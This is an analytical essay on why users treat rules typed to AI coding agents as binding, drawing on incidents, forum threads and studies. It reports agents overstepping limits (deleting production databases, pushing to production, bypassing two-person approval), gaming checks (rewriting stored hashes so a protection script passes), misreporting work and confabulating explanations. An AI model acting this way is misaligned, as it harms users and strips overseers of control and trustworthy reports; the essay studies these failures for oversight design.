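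In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another group at Anthropic (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. People usually explain such sums this way, so a model trained on their writing would be expected to do the same.

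Of the 2026 results, Kruthof's proposal-writing test comes closest to an agent checking itself against a list of rules. In their own checklists, the models marked almost every departure as compliant, but no user had complained to them about a particular breach. Crane's agent was responding to a complaint, which may help explain why its account was so thorough.

### What a model can know about its own processing

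An agent questioned in the same session usually has the log of what it did, and often its own earlier reasoning, so its answer can be far better than chance. Critics of the PocketOS confession sometimes went further than the evidence allows. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a FreeBSD Forums thread about Crane's post, a member wrote that one might as well take a confession from a tarot deck, but a tarot deck has no record of what it did.

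The model may have more information than the log contains. To continue a conversation, a language model uses internal values computed from all the earlier text, including the text of its own action. As long as that text is unchanged, those values still carry traces of the processing that led to the action, so it is too strong to claim that the model has no access to that processing. Experiments are needed to determine how much of this information reaches its answers.

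In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a version of the outsider check. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same records to predict that behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. Llama seems to have drawn on something about itself that the records didn't contain. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

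In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept in Anthropic's models, added that pattern while a model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It almost never claimed to notice anything when he had added nothing.

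A second experiment in that paper bears on whether an agent can tell an accident from a choice. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word a mistake. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for writing it. Whether it accepted the word thus depended partly on its earlier internal state, which counts as a limited form of introspection. But the reason was made up, and a reader could not have known that from the wording.

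### Training models to confess

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make models' admissions more dependable through training. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) had a version of GPT-5 give its normal answer and then write a confession, in which it listed the instructions it was supposed to follow, judged whether it had followed each one, and reported anything it was unsure about. During training, the confession was scored only on its honesty, and that score had no effect on the main answer's score, so a model that cheated on a task would lose nothing by admitting it.

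The researchers then tested the model in situations designed to bring out misbehaviour. The probability that it broke an instruction and failed to confess was 4.4%, averaged over these tests. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it failed to confess, so it doesn't mean the model admitted 95.6% of its violations.

Unlike the reply Crane received, this kind of confession can reveal a violation that nobody has noticed, because the model writes it after every answer without being accused. The online shop's harness could request one at the end of each job and alert the developer if the agent reported touching production. The report would come too late to stop the action, and OpenAI presents confessions as a way to find misbehaviour rather than prevent it. A model that doesn't recognise that its action broke the rule would also have nothing to report. The training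 rewards the model for correctly reporting whether it complied, which is easier to check than an explanation of why it didn't.

### What readers take from a confession

Press coverage of PocketOS shows how quickly people turn an agent's reply into a story about a person. Farrant, in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, called the reply an apology, although it never says sorry in the text Crane quoted. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reported that the agent "exclaimed" the line about guessing and outlined the rules "it had been programmed to follow". *AI agents behaving badly*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, said the agent swore when Crane questioned it. But the line about guessing looks like a quotation from the agent's instructions. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database,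 Debases Itself Further in Confession* read it that way, and doubted that a chatbot that had just contributed to a serious mistake could assign blame accurately.

When a person apologizes for breaking a rule, we assume they knew the rule, could have followed it, and will act differently next time. Applied to an agent, each of these assumptions supports the belief that a stated rule binds it. If the agent knew the rule and chose to break it, then the rule was in force and only the agent's conduct was at fault. If the agent has learned from the mistake, the same rule should hold from now on. One reader of Baude's post wrote, perhaps joking, that "Claude has learned a lesson and he is very sorry".

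Experiments suggest that apologies from machines change how people feel about them, though less dependably than one might expect. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) studied apologies made by people, asking participants to judge a job applicant accused of mishandling a tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial if the error seemed to come from a lack of skill, but less if it seemed to come from dishonesty. If the same holds for agents, one that admits carelessness should recover more trust than one that admits ignoring its principles.

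In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had people follow a robot guide through a simulated building, where it first led them badly. An apology or promise right after the failure did little to persuade people to follow the robot again. The same kind of statement persuaded more people when it came during a simulated emergency, as they were deciding whether to follow the robot.

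How human-like an agent seems affects which apology restores more trust. In *How Should Intelligent Agents Apologize to Restore Trust?* (Kim and Song, 2021), a computer agent gave bad investment advice and then apologized. People regained more trust if the agent seemed human-like and blamed itself, or if it seemed machine-like and blamed something external. A programming agent that writes "I violated every principle" in fluent first-person English also seems human-like and blames itself.

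An agent's apology restores less trust after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) paired people with a robot co-worker that made several mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of the four fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denials were the least effective.

These studies measured trust in scripted robots and advisers, and none involved a language model that had broken a written rule. They also didn't measure whether people expected the machine to follow the next instruction. A user might feel better about an agent after an apology and still withdraw its access to the database. But the studies do show a weakness in apologies as evidence, and it applies to language models too. The researchers wrote the machines' statements in advance, and the statements didn't change how the machines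 worked, so any trust they restored had no basis in better performance.

### What reaches the next session

Within one session, a confession repeats the rule shortly before the agent's next action, which may make another violation less likely until compaction removes the confession. It does not change the model, because language models are "memory-less functions", as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* puts it. A new session therefore starts without the confession or a record of what led to it, unless something outside the model has stored them.

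In another Hacker News thread, a commenter concluded that an agent can't learn from its mistakes and will never produce any output that makes later agents safer. The first half is right about the model that a user runs from one day to the next. The second goes too far, because several things can outlast the session:

- **A saved note.** The harness can load it next time, as with the "hard rule" that Yue's agent claimed to have written to its memory. The note is then another stated rule, with the weaknesses of the first.
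- **A new model.** A company may train a later version on examples of such failures. The user can't see whether an incident contributed, and an apology in a chat doesn't bring it about.
- **A changed limit.** PocketOS can cancel the token, and Railway has already made deletions reversible for 48 hours. Both apply to every later session, including sessions with a different agent.

An agent can help with the last of these if its reply contains facts the user can check, not just a promise to be more careful. The PocketOS reply raised the possibility that staging and production shared a volume, which Crane could check in his Railway account whether or not the agent had "guessed".

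## How people explain a broken rule afterwards

Users and commentators have their own explanations for why an agent broke a rule, in addition to the one the agent gives. The explanation they settle on affects how they try to fix the problem. Someone who thinks the agent disobeyed may reprimand it, while someone who thinks nothing enforced the rule may change a permission. Most explanations in forum posts, bug reports and press coverage fall into five groups.

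| Explanation | What it assumes about the rule | Repair it suggests | Does the original belief survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent disobeyed or lied | It was an order, and the agent understood it | A reprimand, a demand for an admission, a different model | Yes, as a binding order |
| The rule was badly worded | A clearer rule would have held | Stricter or longer instructions | Yes, in either version |
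| The product is defective | It was a setting that the program failed to apply | A bug report, an update, a different product | Usually, as a settings change |
| The user was careless | It depends on what the user neglected | Better prompts, closer checking, backups | Sometimes |
| No enforced limit existed | It was text that the model could fail to follow | A deny rule, a hook, a withheld password | No |

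People often give several of these explanations at once, and they don't always notice when two of them conflict.

### A "hard constraint setting" and agents that lie

A post on Google's developer forum, *Agent not follow hard constraint*, combines two of the explanations. The writer had set up a "hard constraint" that required Antigravity, Google's programming agent, to do a job with specific tools. The writer complains that the agents were lying, completed the job while "violating hard constraint setting", and had to be caught several times "until they admit and change their procedures".

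The writer describes the rule as a setting but its failure as misconduct. Words like "lying" and "admit" suit a dispute with an employee who knew the rule, rather than a problem with a setting. Together, the two descriptions protect the belief that telling agents a rule configures them. If the writer can blame the failure on the agents' dishonesty, there is no reason to question the "hard constraint" itself.

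This reading may put too much weight on a few words. The writer says they are not a programmer and may not use the proper terms, so "setting" could mean something they had set up. "Lying" could refer to a false report about which tools the agent had used. The writer also doesn't say where they had put the constraint.

The agents changed their procedures after the admissions, which made the admissions seem effective. But a complaint also repeats the rule, and that can improve compliance for a while, whatever caused the violation.

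The writer ends by asking how to control the problem. Someone replied that instructions from files such as AGENTS.md are a small part of a much larger built-in prompt, which is close to the correct explanation. But they added that Gemini models "never listened" to system instructions, and recommended patience. They didn't suggest removing the tools the agent wasn't supposed to use.

### Disobedience and lying

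Users of Cursor describe similar disputes on its forum. In *AI Assistant Ignores User Instructions and Makes Unauthorized Changes*, a user who had told the agent "I'm the leader, you're the wingman" complained that it kept saying it understood and then acting without permission. In *Agent repeatedly ignores user rules and makes changes beyond explicit scope*, another user recorded violations in files with names like `note_of_shame.txt`. Jason Lemkin's complaint about ignored orders and participant P12's conclusion that Codex had worked around refusals belong to the same group.

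A third Cursor user had a rule close to "never touch production". According to blooming, in *Cursor Agent Knowingly Ignored Global Rules*, the rule told the agent not to push any code or files to production databases. The agent ran `npx supabase db push` against the production database anyway, then noted in its summary that this violated the rule. Blooming's title says the agent broke the rule knowingly, which contradicts the statement in the report that it "clearly did not look over the rules". The agent's summary doesn't show whether it took the rule into account before the push, because the model wrote the summary afterwards.

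Users who say that an agent lied are often describing a false report. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied records of 20,574 sessions with programming agents in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work, for example by claiming that a test had passed. Some of these false reports were about a condition the developer had set. A log can show that such a report was false, but not that the agent intended to deceive.

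### Wording

Blaming the wording makes the belief hard to disprove, because each violation seems to show only that the latest wording wasn't good enough. In *Composer having a run on neglecting rules*, a user added a rule against refactoring (restructuring code) without permission, after the agent's first unwanted refactor. The user also had a rule that a question was not a request for changes, but when the user asked what a piece of code was for, the agent deleted it. When the user then asked the agent to amend the incident report, it also changed the application's code.

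Vendors encourage users to look for the fault in their wording. Anthropic tells users that if an instructions file has loaded and Claude still doesn't follow an instruction, "the issue is likely how the instruction is written". In *Cursor neglecting STRICT rules on a regular base*, a Cursor employee acknowledged a known problem but recommended a different type of rules file for "the most reliable enforcement", with a sample rule that ended "No exceptions." Such advice may well reduce violations, but users who follow it can keep rewording their rules without learning that even the best wording may fail.

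In Tang and colleagues' data, poor wording explains many misunderstandings but few broken constraints. Agents violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the episodes, and the researchers attributed 73.68% of these violations to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. Vague or incomplete instructions accounted for 44.10% of the episodes in which the agent misread what the developer wanted.

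These attributions are uncertain, however. The language model that assigned causes matched the experts' agreed answers in 72% of a sample, and the experts had initially agreed with each other in only 65%. The category for failure to follow a clear instruction included cases that fitted no more specific cause. A conversation log shows that a developer typed a constraint but may not show whether compaction later removed it, so in some of these cases the agent may no longer have had the rule. The causes are also the researchers' judgements, not the developers' own explanations.

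The Cursor employee who replied to blooming suggested fixes that fit two different explanations of the broken rule. The employee advised phrasing rules positively, because "don't do X" is often harder for models to follow. But prohibitions held up best in Kruthof's test, which involved research proposals rather than commands. The employee also suggested a hook to block the command and advised against giving agents write access to production. Either would have stopped this push, while new wording might only have made it less likely.

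### Calling it a bug

A user who reports a broken rule as a bug usually expects the company to make the rule work. In *Critical Bug Report*, netcyber described typed instructions to wait as "safety gates" that Gemini had overridden. *Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules* is a report from a user who had written numerous rules against running automatic formatting on a whole project. This user blamed the "fundamental nature" of the model or the agent, but still asked whether a system prompt, which is more text, could fix the problem.

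Users may still call a broken rule a bug after someone correctly explains how rules work. In *The agent is ignoring the Rules*, a Cursor user called droslean had forbidden the agent to add anything unrequested, but it added support for HEAD, an extra type of web request, and a test for it. A Cursor employee explained that rules are "strong guidance" in the prompt and cannot block an action. The user replied that if this behaviour was normal, it "proves my point", and continued to call it a bug.

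In one thread, droslean blamed the product, the agent and possibly themselves for the broken rule. In a transcript that droslean posted, the agent agreed with the user that it was fair to call the failure a product bug and said that rules are "not hints". This contradicts the company's description of the feature, even though the agent is part of the company's product. Later in the thread, droslean described the agent as going "rogue", asked how to make it respect the rules, and finally asked what the team was doing wrong.

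The complaint doesn't prove that droslean misunderstood, because a customer can know that a rule is only text and still think a company shouldn't sell a feature called "Rules" that works this way. Cursor's "Enforce this rule" box somewhat strengthens that argument. The customer still holds the original belief only if they also expect the next update to make the rule's text binding.

The correct explanation was also of limited use to droslean. The employee recommended hooks, but later conceded that a hook would not have caught the agent adding HEAD support, which was an ordinary edit to files it was allowed to change. The rule "do not add anything I didn't ask for" has no simple equivalent in a permissions file, and neither do most of the rules in Yan's study.

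### The careless user and the moral crumple zone

In *Regarding Antigravity's recent rampage*, a user wondered whether failing to configure an instructions folder had made the agent act on its own, and asked, "Is this all just my own responsibility?" Such self-blame preserves the belief that telling an agent a rule configures it, because it implies that a more careful setup would have worked. Readers who blamed Jer Crane for PocketOS's exposed token and missing backups also accused a user of carelessness, but their explanation didn't depend on written rules being effective.

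In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people judged scenarios in which an AI behaved badly. Some participants blamed the human in every scenario, most often for not understanding what the AI could and couldn't do. More experienced users often blamed poor prompting, which is an observer's version of the wording explanation. Others blamed the programmer.

Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" offers one reason why blame falls on the user. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) explains that a person becomes a moral crumple zone by absorbing the blame for an accident they did not fully control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the operators at Chernobyl and to the human driver of an automated Uber test car that struck and killed someone in 2018. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), observers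 tend to blame the nearest human because that person's failure to step in is the most obvious cause, even though others may be more culpable.

The idea only partly fits the agent cases. Crane was the nearest human, and many readers blamed him first, even though Railway's design had made the deletion immediate. But he ran the company and had more control over its passwords and backups than a safety driver has over a car's software. Summer Yue blamed herself, calling the deletion of her inbox a rookie mistake. In the Replit case, most of the blame went to the vendor, whose chief executive said such a deletion should never be possible.

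When an agent confesses, people can blame it instead of how it was set up. If readers accept "I violated every principle I was given" as an admission of guilt, they may ask less about the token or the missing confirmation step. Unlike a safety driver, the agent loses nothing by taking the blame. Experiments could test whether confessions divert blame this way.

### Experiments on blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran the closest experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They told 50 people in the United Kingdom and the United States about a user who asked an AI to generate money. The AI chose to do so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

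Another experiment added a developer who had skipped security tests and a user who left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the user fell compared with the earlier version, while those of the AI hardly changed. Participants also didn't treat an AI quite like an employee. For hacking banks in response to the same harmless request, a human received an average blame rating of 94 and an AI received 74.

These results fit Crane's own reaction, since his agent had a harmless task and chose a destructive way to do it. They fit his critics' reactions less well. If the critics had reacted like the participants, the failings Crane pointed to at two vendors should have reduced the blame he received. But the banking story included no exposed token or missing backup that participants could blame on the user. The critics had also chosen to comment on a technical story, so they weren't a representative sample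 of the public.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw an AI, and a support system left each of them six, four, two or one possible intervention. The number of options did not affect how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI or its developer. A user who can only approve or reject an agent's request may likewise not blame the company for offering so few choices, though the study did not test this.

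None of these experiments involved an agent breaking a rule that its user had written. No published controlled study appears to examine how people explain such a violation, so the evidence comes from individual posts and research on related kinds of blame.

### Recognising that nothing enforced the rule

Some users reach the correct explanation themselves. In *Agent ignored RESET and workspace rules despite hash locks and 134 tests*, James_Kayten (2026) described more than ten sessions of work on a Mac application. Typing RESET was supposed to stop the agent, but the agent restated its checklist and kept editing. The user concluded that the rules were "honor-system only" and asked Cursor to block forbidden changes mechanically.

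The project already had one mechanical check, a script that compared each protected file with a stored hash (a short code that changes when the file does). The agent updated the stored hashes to match its own changes, so the check passed. A Cursor employee advised keeping such checks where the agent can't edit them.

The other explanations persisted alongside the correct one. In a later message, James_Kayten wrote that AI models had "lied" about finishing work, then called AI a "massively capable guessing machine". They also estimated that they spent 30% of their subscription time finding better instructions. Another participant in the thread distinguished "guidance" from a "guardrail" and suggested that products should make the difference much more visible.

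Some users want an agent to obey their instructions, even when a setting could enforce the same limit. In replies to a report by Rakly3 (2025), a Cursor employee recommended a setting that prevents file deletion. Another user, vibe-qa, replied that the setting didn't change the fact that the agent had ignored the user.

People can also be wrong when they explain a broken rule by saying that no enforced limit existed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 involving Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. Production changes normally needed approval from two people, but the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass that check. It then deleted and recreated a system, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

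### Why these cases cannot be counted

Repairs are easier to count than explanations. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) classified failures in 163,487 Reddit posts and then surveyed 73 experienced users. The posts contained 6,623 descriptions of failures, 13.0% of which involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction. Survey participants each read descriptions of five types of failure and said how they would respond. Changing the instructions was the most common longer-term repair among people who had experienced the failure, at 36%. People who had only imagined it were more likely to suggest changing permissions.

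People evidently don't always turn to enforced limits after experiencing a failure. But we can't infer what they believe from the repair they choose. After an agent exceeded its authority, one participant wrote explicit limits, added an automated check and reviewed every change. Someone who does all three may have little faith in the written limits. Mittal and colleagues coded failures and repairs, but not how users explained the failures.

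A classification of publicly reported incidents has the same gap. Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University searched the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which had a combined 3,754 records. They selected 695 incidents and developed 12 failure modes, and an incident could fall under more than one. They coded 81 incidents as insufficient control, meaning that users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. They coded 261 as boundary violations, in which the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated.

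Only some of the 81 cases involve broken rules. "Unfollowed constraints", such as the Replit freeze, are one pattern in that group, and the researchers don't count them separately. The group also includes the case of a man who could not use his phone to stop his Alexa speaker from playing loud music at two in the morning. Boundary violations often involve no stated rule. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The researchers use the PocketOS deletion and Yue's inbox to illustrate two other modes, so broken rules are spread across the classification.

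The figures also cannot show how common such failures are, because a rate would require knowing how often agents could have broken a rule but didn't, which no repository records. Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn that public records probably favour severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and miss failures that companies catch internally. A check of 280 records outside their selection found 23 more incidents that belonged in it.

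Online complaints have similar problems. In Mittal and colleagues' study, the frequency of a type of failure on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many survey participants had experienced it. Trends can also differ between sources. The share of failures to follow instructions or plans fell in the Reddit posts between January 2025 and June 2026, while the share of constraint violations rose in Tang and colleagues' session logs over much of the same period. The two categories differ, but neither trend can be generalized to all agents.

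Public records contain even less evidence of what users believed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues coded observable events rather than anyone's state of mind, and the repositories don't record how independently each agent was working. When a report quotes a user, the user is usually speaking after the failure. By then they know the agent broke the rule and may have read its confession, so the quotation is poor evidence of what they expected when they wrote the rule.

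## Whether correcting the belief changes what users do

A user who learns that nothing enforces a written rule still has to act on it, for instance by setting a deny rule or withholding a password. Researchers have tested parts of this step. Some gave people real controls and watched how they used them, and others tried to change how people picture a language model, but none did both.

### A simulated day with enforced rules

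Yan tested real controls on people who work outside the software industry. Yan recruited adults in the United States online in August 2026, paid them $10 each and analysed results from 113 of them. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

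Participants worked under one of three designs:

- They approved or refused every action themselves.
- A model reviewed the actions and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred ten, including all seven overreach actions, and could not block anything itself.
- They set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Software then applied the rules exactly.

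| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on rules and requests | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group, so the other two groups did not do better by refusing more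 of everything.

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later recruited more participants only for the group with its own rules, which could have distorted the comparison. However, the gaps were wider, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, among the 94 people first assigned at random, though only 16 of them had set rules.

### What an "ask" rule leaves open

The software applied the rules correctly. Protection was weak because of the rules participants chose and the answers they gave later. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, the software asked them about 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through when asked.

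An enforced "ask" rule is more dependable than the sentence "ask me first", which a model may fail to follow, but it guarantees only that the user will be asked. If the online shop's developer sets an ask rule for `git push`, Claude Code will pause before each matching push, but the developer can still click "yes" on the fortieth one without reading it. Enforcement prevents an action only if somebody has decided against it, in advance or when the request arrives.

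Choosing "ask" was often reasonable, because three of the four categories covered both necessary actions and overreach. The few "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. In the fourth category, private information, every action was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful. Participants did not know this when they set their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" while 10 chose "never".

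Some people also changed their minds. Before the day began, all participants had said how the assistant should handle eight example situations. In the group with its own rules, 56 overreach actions reached participants who had answered "never" to a matching example but set an "ask" rule, and they approved 24.

It is unclear why this group approved so many requests. Selection may be part of the reason, since anyone who strongly objected to an action could block it with a "never" rule and would not see the request. But it can hardly explain the whole gap. Even if participants would have refused every overreach action that did not reach them, they would have approved 133 out of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% for people asked to approve every action. Participants may also have felt safer because they had already set rules. Yan did not test this, but participants reported feeling highly in control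 under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

Yan suggests showing people examples of the requests an "ask" rule will produce before they choose it. A product could also turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones.

The experiment put no real money or messages at risk and took about 11 minutes, so people may decide differently about their own accounts. It also did not measure what anyone believed about stated rules. Participants had real settings, and the questions at the end covered effort, uncertainty, control, willingness to use the design, and whether they understood what each decision allowed or denied. None covered what they would expect after typing "never spend money" to an agent. The study shows that a person can have an enforced control and still be poorly protected, but it can't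 show whether someone who gives up the mistaken belief will use such a control well.

### What developers do with the controls they have

Developers have had enforced controls for some time, but public projects contain far more written instructions. Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, examined 2,853 GitHub repositories whose files configured at least one AI programming tool. In February 2026, 90.6% had a context file such as CLAUDE.md. Among repositories set up for Claude Code, no other mechanism appeared in more than 20%, including the project settings file, where a team can put deny rules and hooks. The researchers suggest that the other mechanisms are new and take more effort to set up than a text file.

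These figures suggest that making an enforced control available is not enough to get teams to share one. They don't show that developers mistake text for enforcement. Many context files explain how to build the project or what its code style is, and a deny rule could not replace them. A developer may also keep permissions in personal settings or withhold a production password, and neither would appear in the repository.

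### Teaching people how models work

Lessons can change how people explain a model's mistakes. In the 2026 study *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, students trained a small language model themselves. The share who attributed wrong output to the training data rose from 13% to 38%, and mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly, fell from 37 to 10. These results concern explanations, and a student might explain a model's mistakes better without using the model any differently.

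In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) held a two-hour workshop at a French middle school and then measured how pupils used a chatbot. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and pupils practised judging answers and revising prompts. Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested prompts, half of which left out information the chatbot needed.

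Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual pupils at random, and they excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the test from the analysis.

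The workshop combined an explanation with practice, so the result does not show that the explanation alone would have worked. People can fail to use what they know if they haven't practiced it. Sarter and Woods found that pilots who understood the automatic throttle forgot to disconnect it. A similar lesson for developers might have them type a rule, keep working until compaction drops it, and then watch what the agent does on a disposable copy of the shop.

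Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict what they did. So if developers said in a survey that they know a written rule is only text, that would be weak evidence that they set enforced limits. Jer Crane could explain the difference between a written rule and an enforced limit, and still counted his written rules as a safeguard.

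### Making models sound less human

If human-like language encourages people to treat a rule as an order, plainer language might discourage it. Experiments on chatbots only partly support this idea. Videos shown by Chen and colleagues changed which mental capacities people attributed to models, but made no overall difference to how often people agreed with a model.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of the same chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, an informal tone and a warm manner. People rated it as more human than the plainest version and wrote more to it, but they trusted both versions about equally, as measured by how many points they gave the chatbot in a game. The conversations were about everyday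 subjects such as food, so the result may not hold for a task with serious consequences.

An earlier survey experiment points to the same conclusion. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, with or without human-like wording. Overall, the wording did not affect whether people trusted the products.

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and they could look up the answers elsewhere. People with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with a neutral one. But whether they checked an answer depended mainly on attitudes they already had. Some always checked and some never did, so changing the chatbot's tone might do little for a person who never checks.

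Nobody in these experiments gave an agent a rule. The closest proposal for programming agents is Miller (2026), *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, which sets out seven rules for removing first-person and emotional language. An agent following them should write "The test fails", without "unfortunately", and "Reading the file" instead of "Let me read the file". The rules also forbid greetings, apologies and expressions of enthusiasm.

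Miller gave Claude Sonnet 4 thirty programming tasks, thirteen times each with the rules and thirteen times without, for 780 short conversations. A program counted words and phrases that suggest a human speaker. It found 1,233 without the rules and 33 with them, and the answers with the rules were about half as long. Miller did not check whether the shorter answers had lost useful content. No users took part in the study, and Miller calls the effect on users' behaviour the most pressing open question.

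The proposal also depends on stated rules. Miller puts the seven rules in a file such as CLAUDE.md and acknowledges that they "do not guarantee compliance". In the test, 27 of the 390 conversations under the rules still contained at least one forbidden expression. Such a failure hardly matters when the expression is a word like "unfortunately". Miller also adds a hook that scans the output for forbidden words.

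Plainer language could also replace one mistaken belief with the other. An agent that would have answered "Understood, I will not do that" might instead write "Production excluded", which no longer sounds like a promise but sounds very much like confirmation that a setting has changed. A more accurate reply would be "Instruction received. Permissions unchanged."

### Interfaces that emphasise the difference from people

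The interface can suggest a person even when the wording doesn't. Cheng and Murthy (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, argue that chat windows take their turn-taking, typing indicators and greetings from the apps people use to message friends. They propose interfaces that show how the model differs from a person. One would present the model as a fire or a generator, to show its energy use, and another as a data centre, to show that it is analysing the user's data. They also propose exaggerating the resemblance to a person until it becomes uncomfortable, for instance with an "employee" who claps loudly after every message.

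The paper is a design essay that leaves tests with users to future work. Its examples also address a different misunderstanding, which is thinking of a model as a colleague. A developer who sees how much electricity a model uses may stop thinking of it that way, but learns nothing about whether an agent will follow the instruction "never touch production."

One of the essay's principles, that a good metaphor should indicate how a system can fail, is more relevant. A product could apply it by labeling each limit with what checks it. The interface might display "read by the model only" beside the developer's sentence and "blocked by the program" beside a deny rule. Several vendors already put a similar warning in their documentation.

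### The advice to treat a model as a compiler

Practical guides often tell developers to stop thinking of an AI assistant as a person. In an article republished by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, a programmer describes saying "you" to AI tools and getting angry when they didn't understand. The article says a model is an "it" and recommends that readers "treat the model like a compiler for instructions".

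A compiler translates code into a form a computer can run by following a fixed procedure, but a model can break a clear instruction without reporting an error. The advice therefore replaces the idea that a rule is an order with the idea that it is part of a program.

It also encourages users to blame their wording. The article tells readers that a wrong result is their own fault for giving the model too little context. On this view, if an assistant makes a foolish change to a database, the user should have told it not to update the database. The online shop's developer had given that instruction, so on the compiler picture the only remaining explanation is that it wasn't clear enough.

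The article's practical advice is better than its comparison. It recommends running tests and asking for diffs, which are line-by-line records of code changes. Neither check depends on the model following instructions, though a diff would not show that a command had deleted live data. The article also recommends restricting the assistant to one folder, which protects the other folders only if software enforces the restriction. Finally, it suggests having the model restate the problem. This can expose a misunderstanding, but Kruthof's results show that a correct restatement is weak evidence of compliance.

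The comparison with a compiler does fit the harness and its deny rules. A developer could still think of that part of the agent as a program, while expecting the model inside it to be less predictable.

### The belief as a useful shortcut

Perhaps the belief does not need correcting. People rely on many simplifications that are false in detail, and "if I tell it not to, it won't" is usually a good prediction. Writing an instruction takes seconds, whereas setting up a sandbox may take hours. Employees also follow orders only most of the time, and managers still delegate to them. If models continue to improve, the prediction will fail less often.

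Recent evidence partly supports this. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave agents programming jobs that tempted them to cross a boundary, for example by using a forbidden route after being denied access through the permitted one. A gate, a program between the agent and the service, blocked and logged any forbidden request. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, 3 times without a file of written rules and 2 times with it. Agents rarely tried to cross the boundaries, but the difference is too small to show that the file was the reason. Dhuri ran each combination only once, and a script error meant that no runs at these boundaries had the rules file without the gate.

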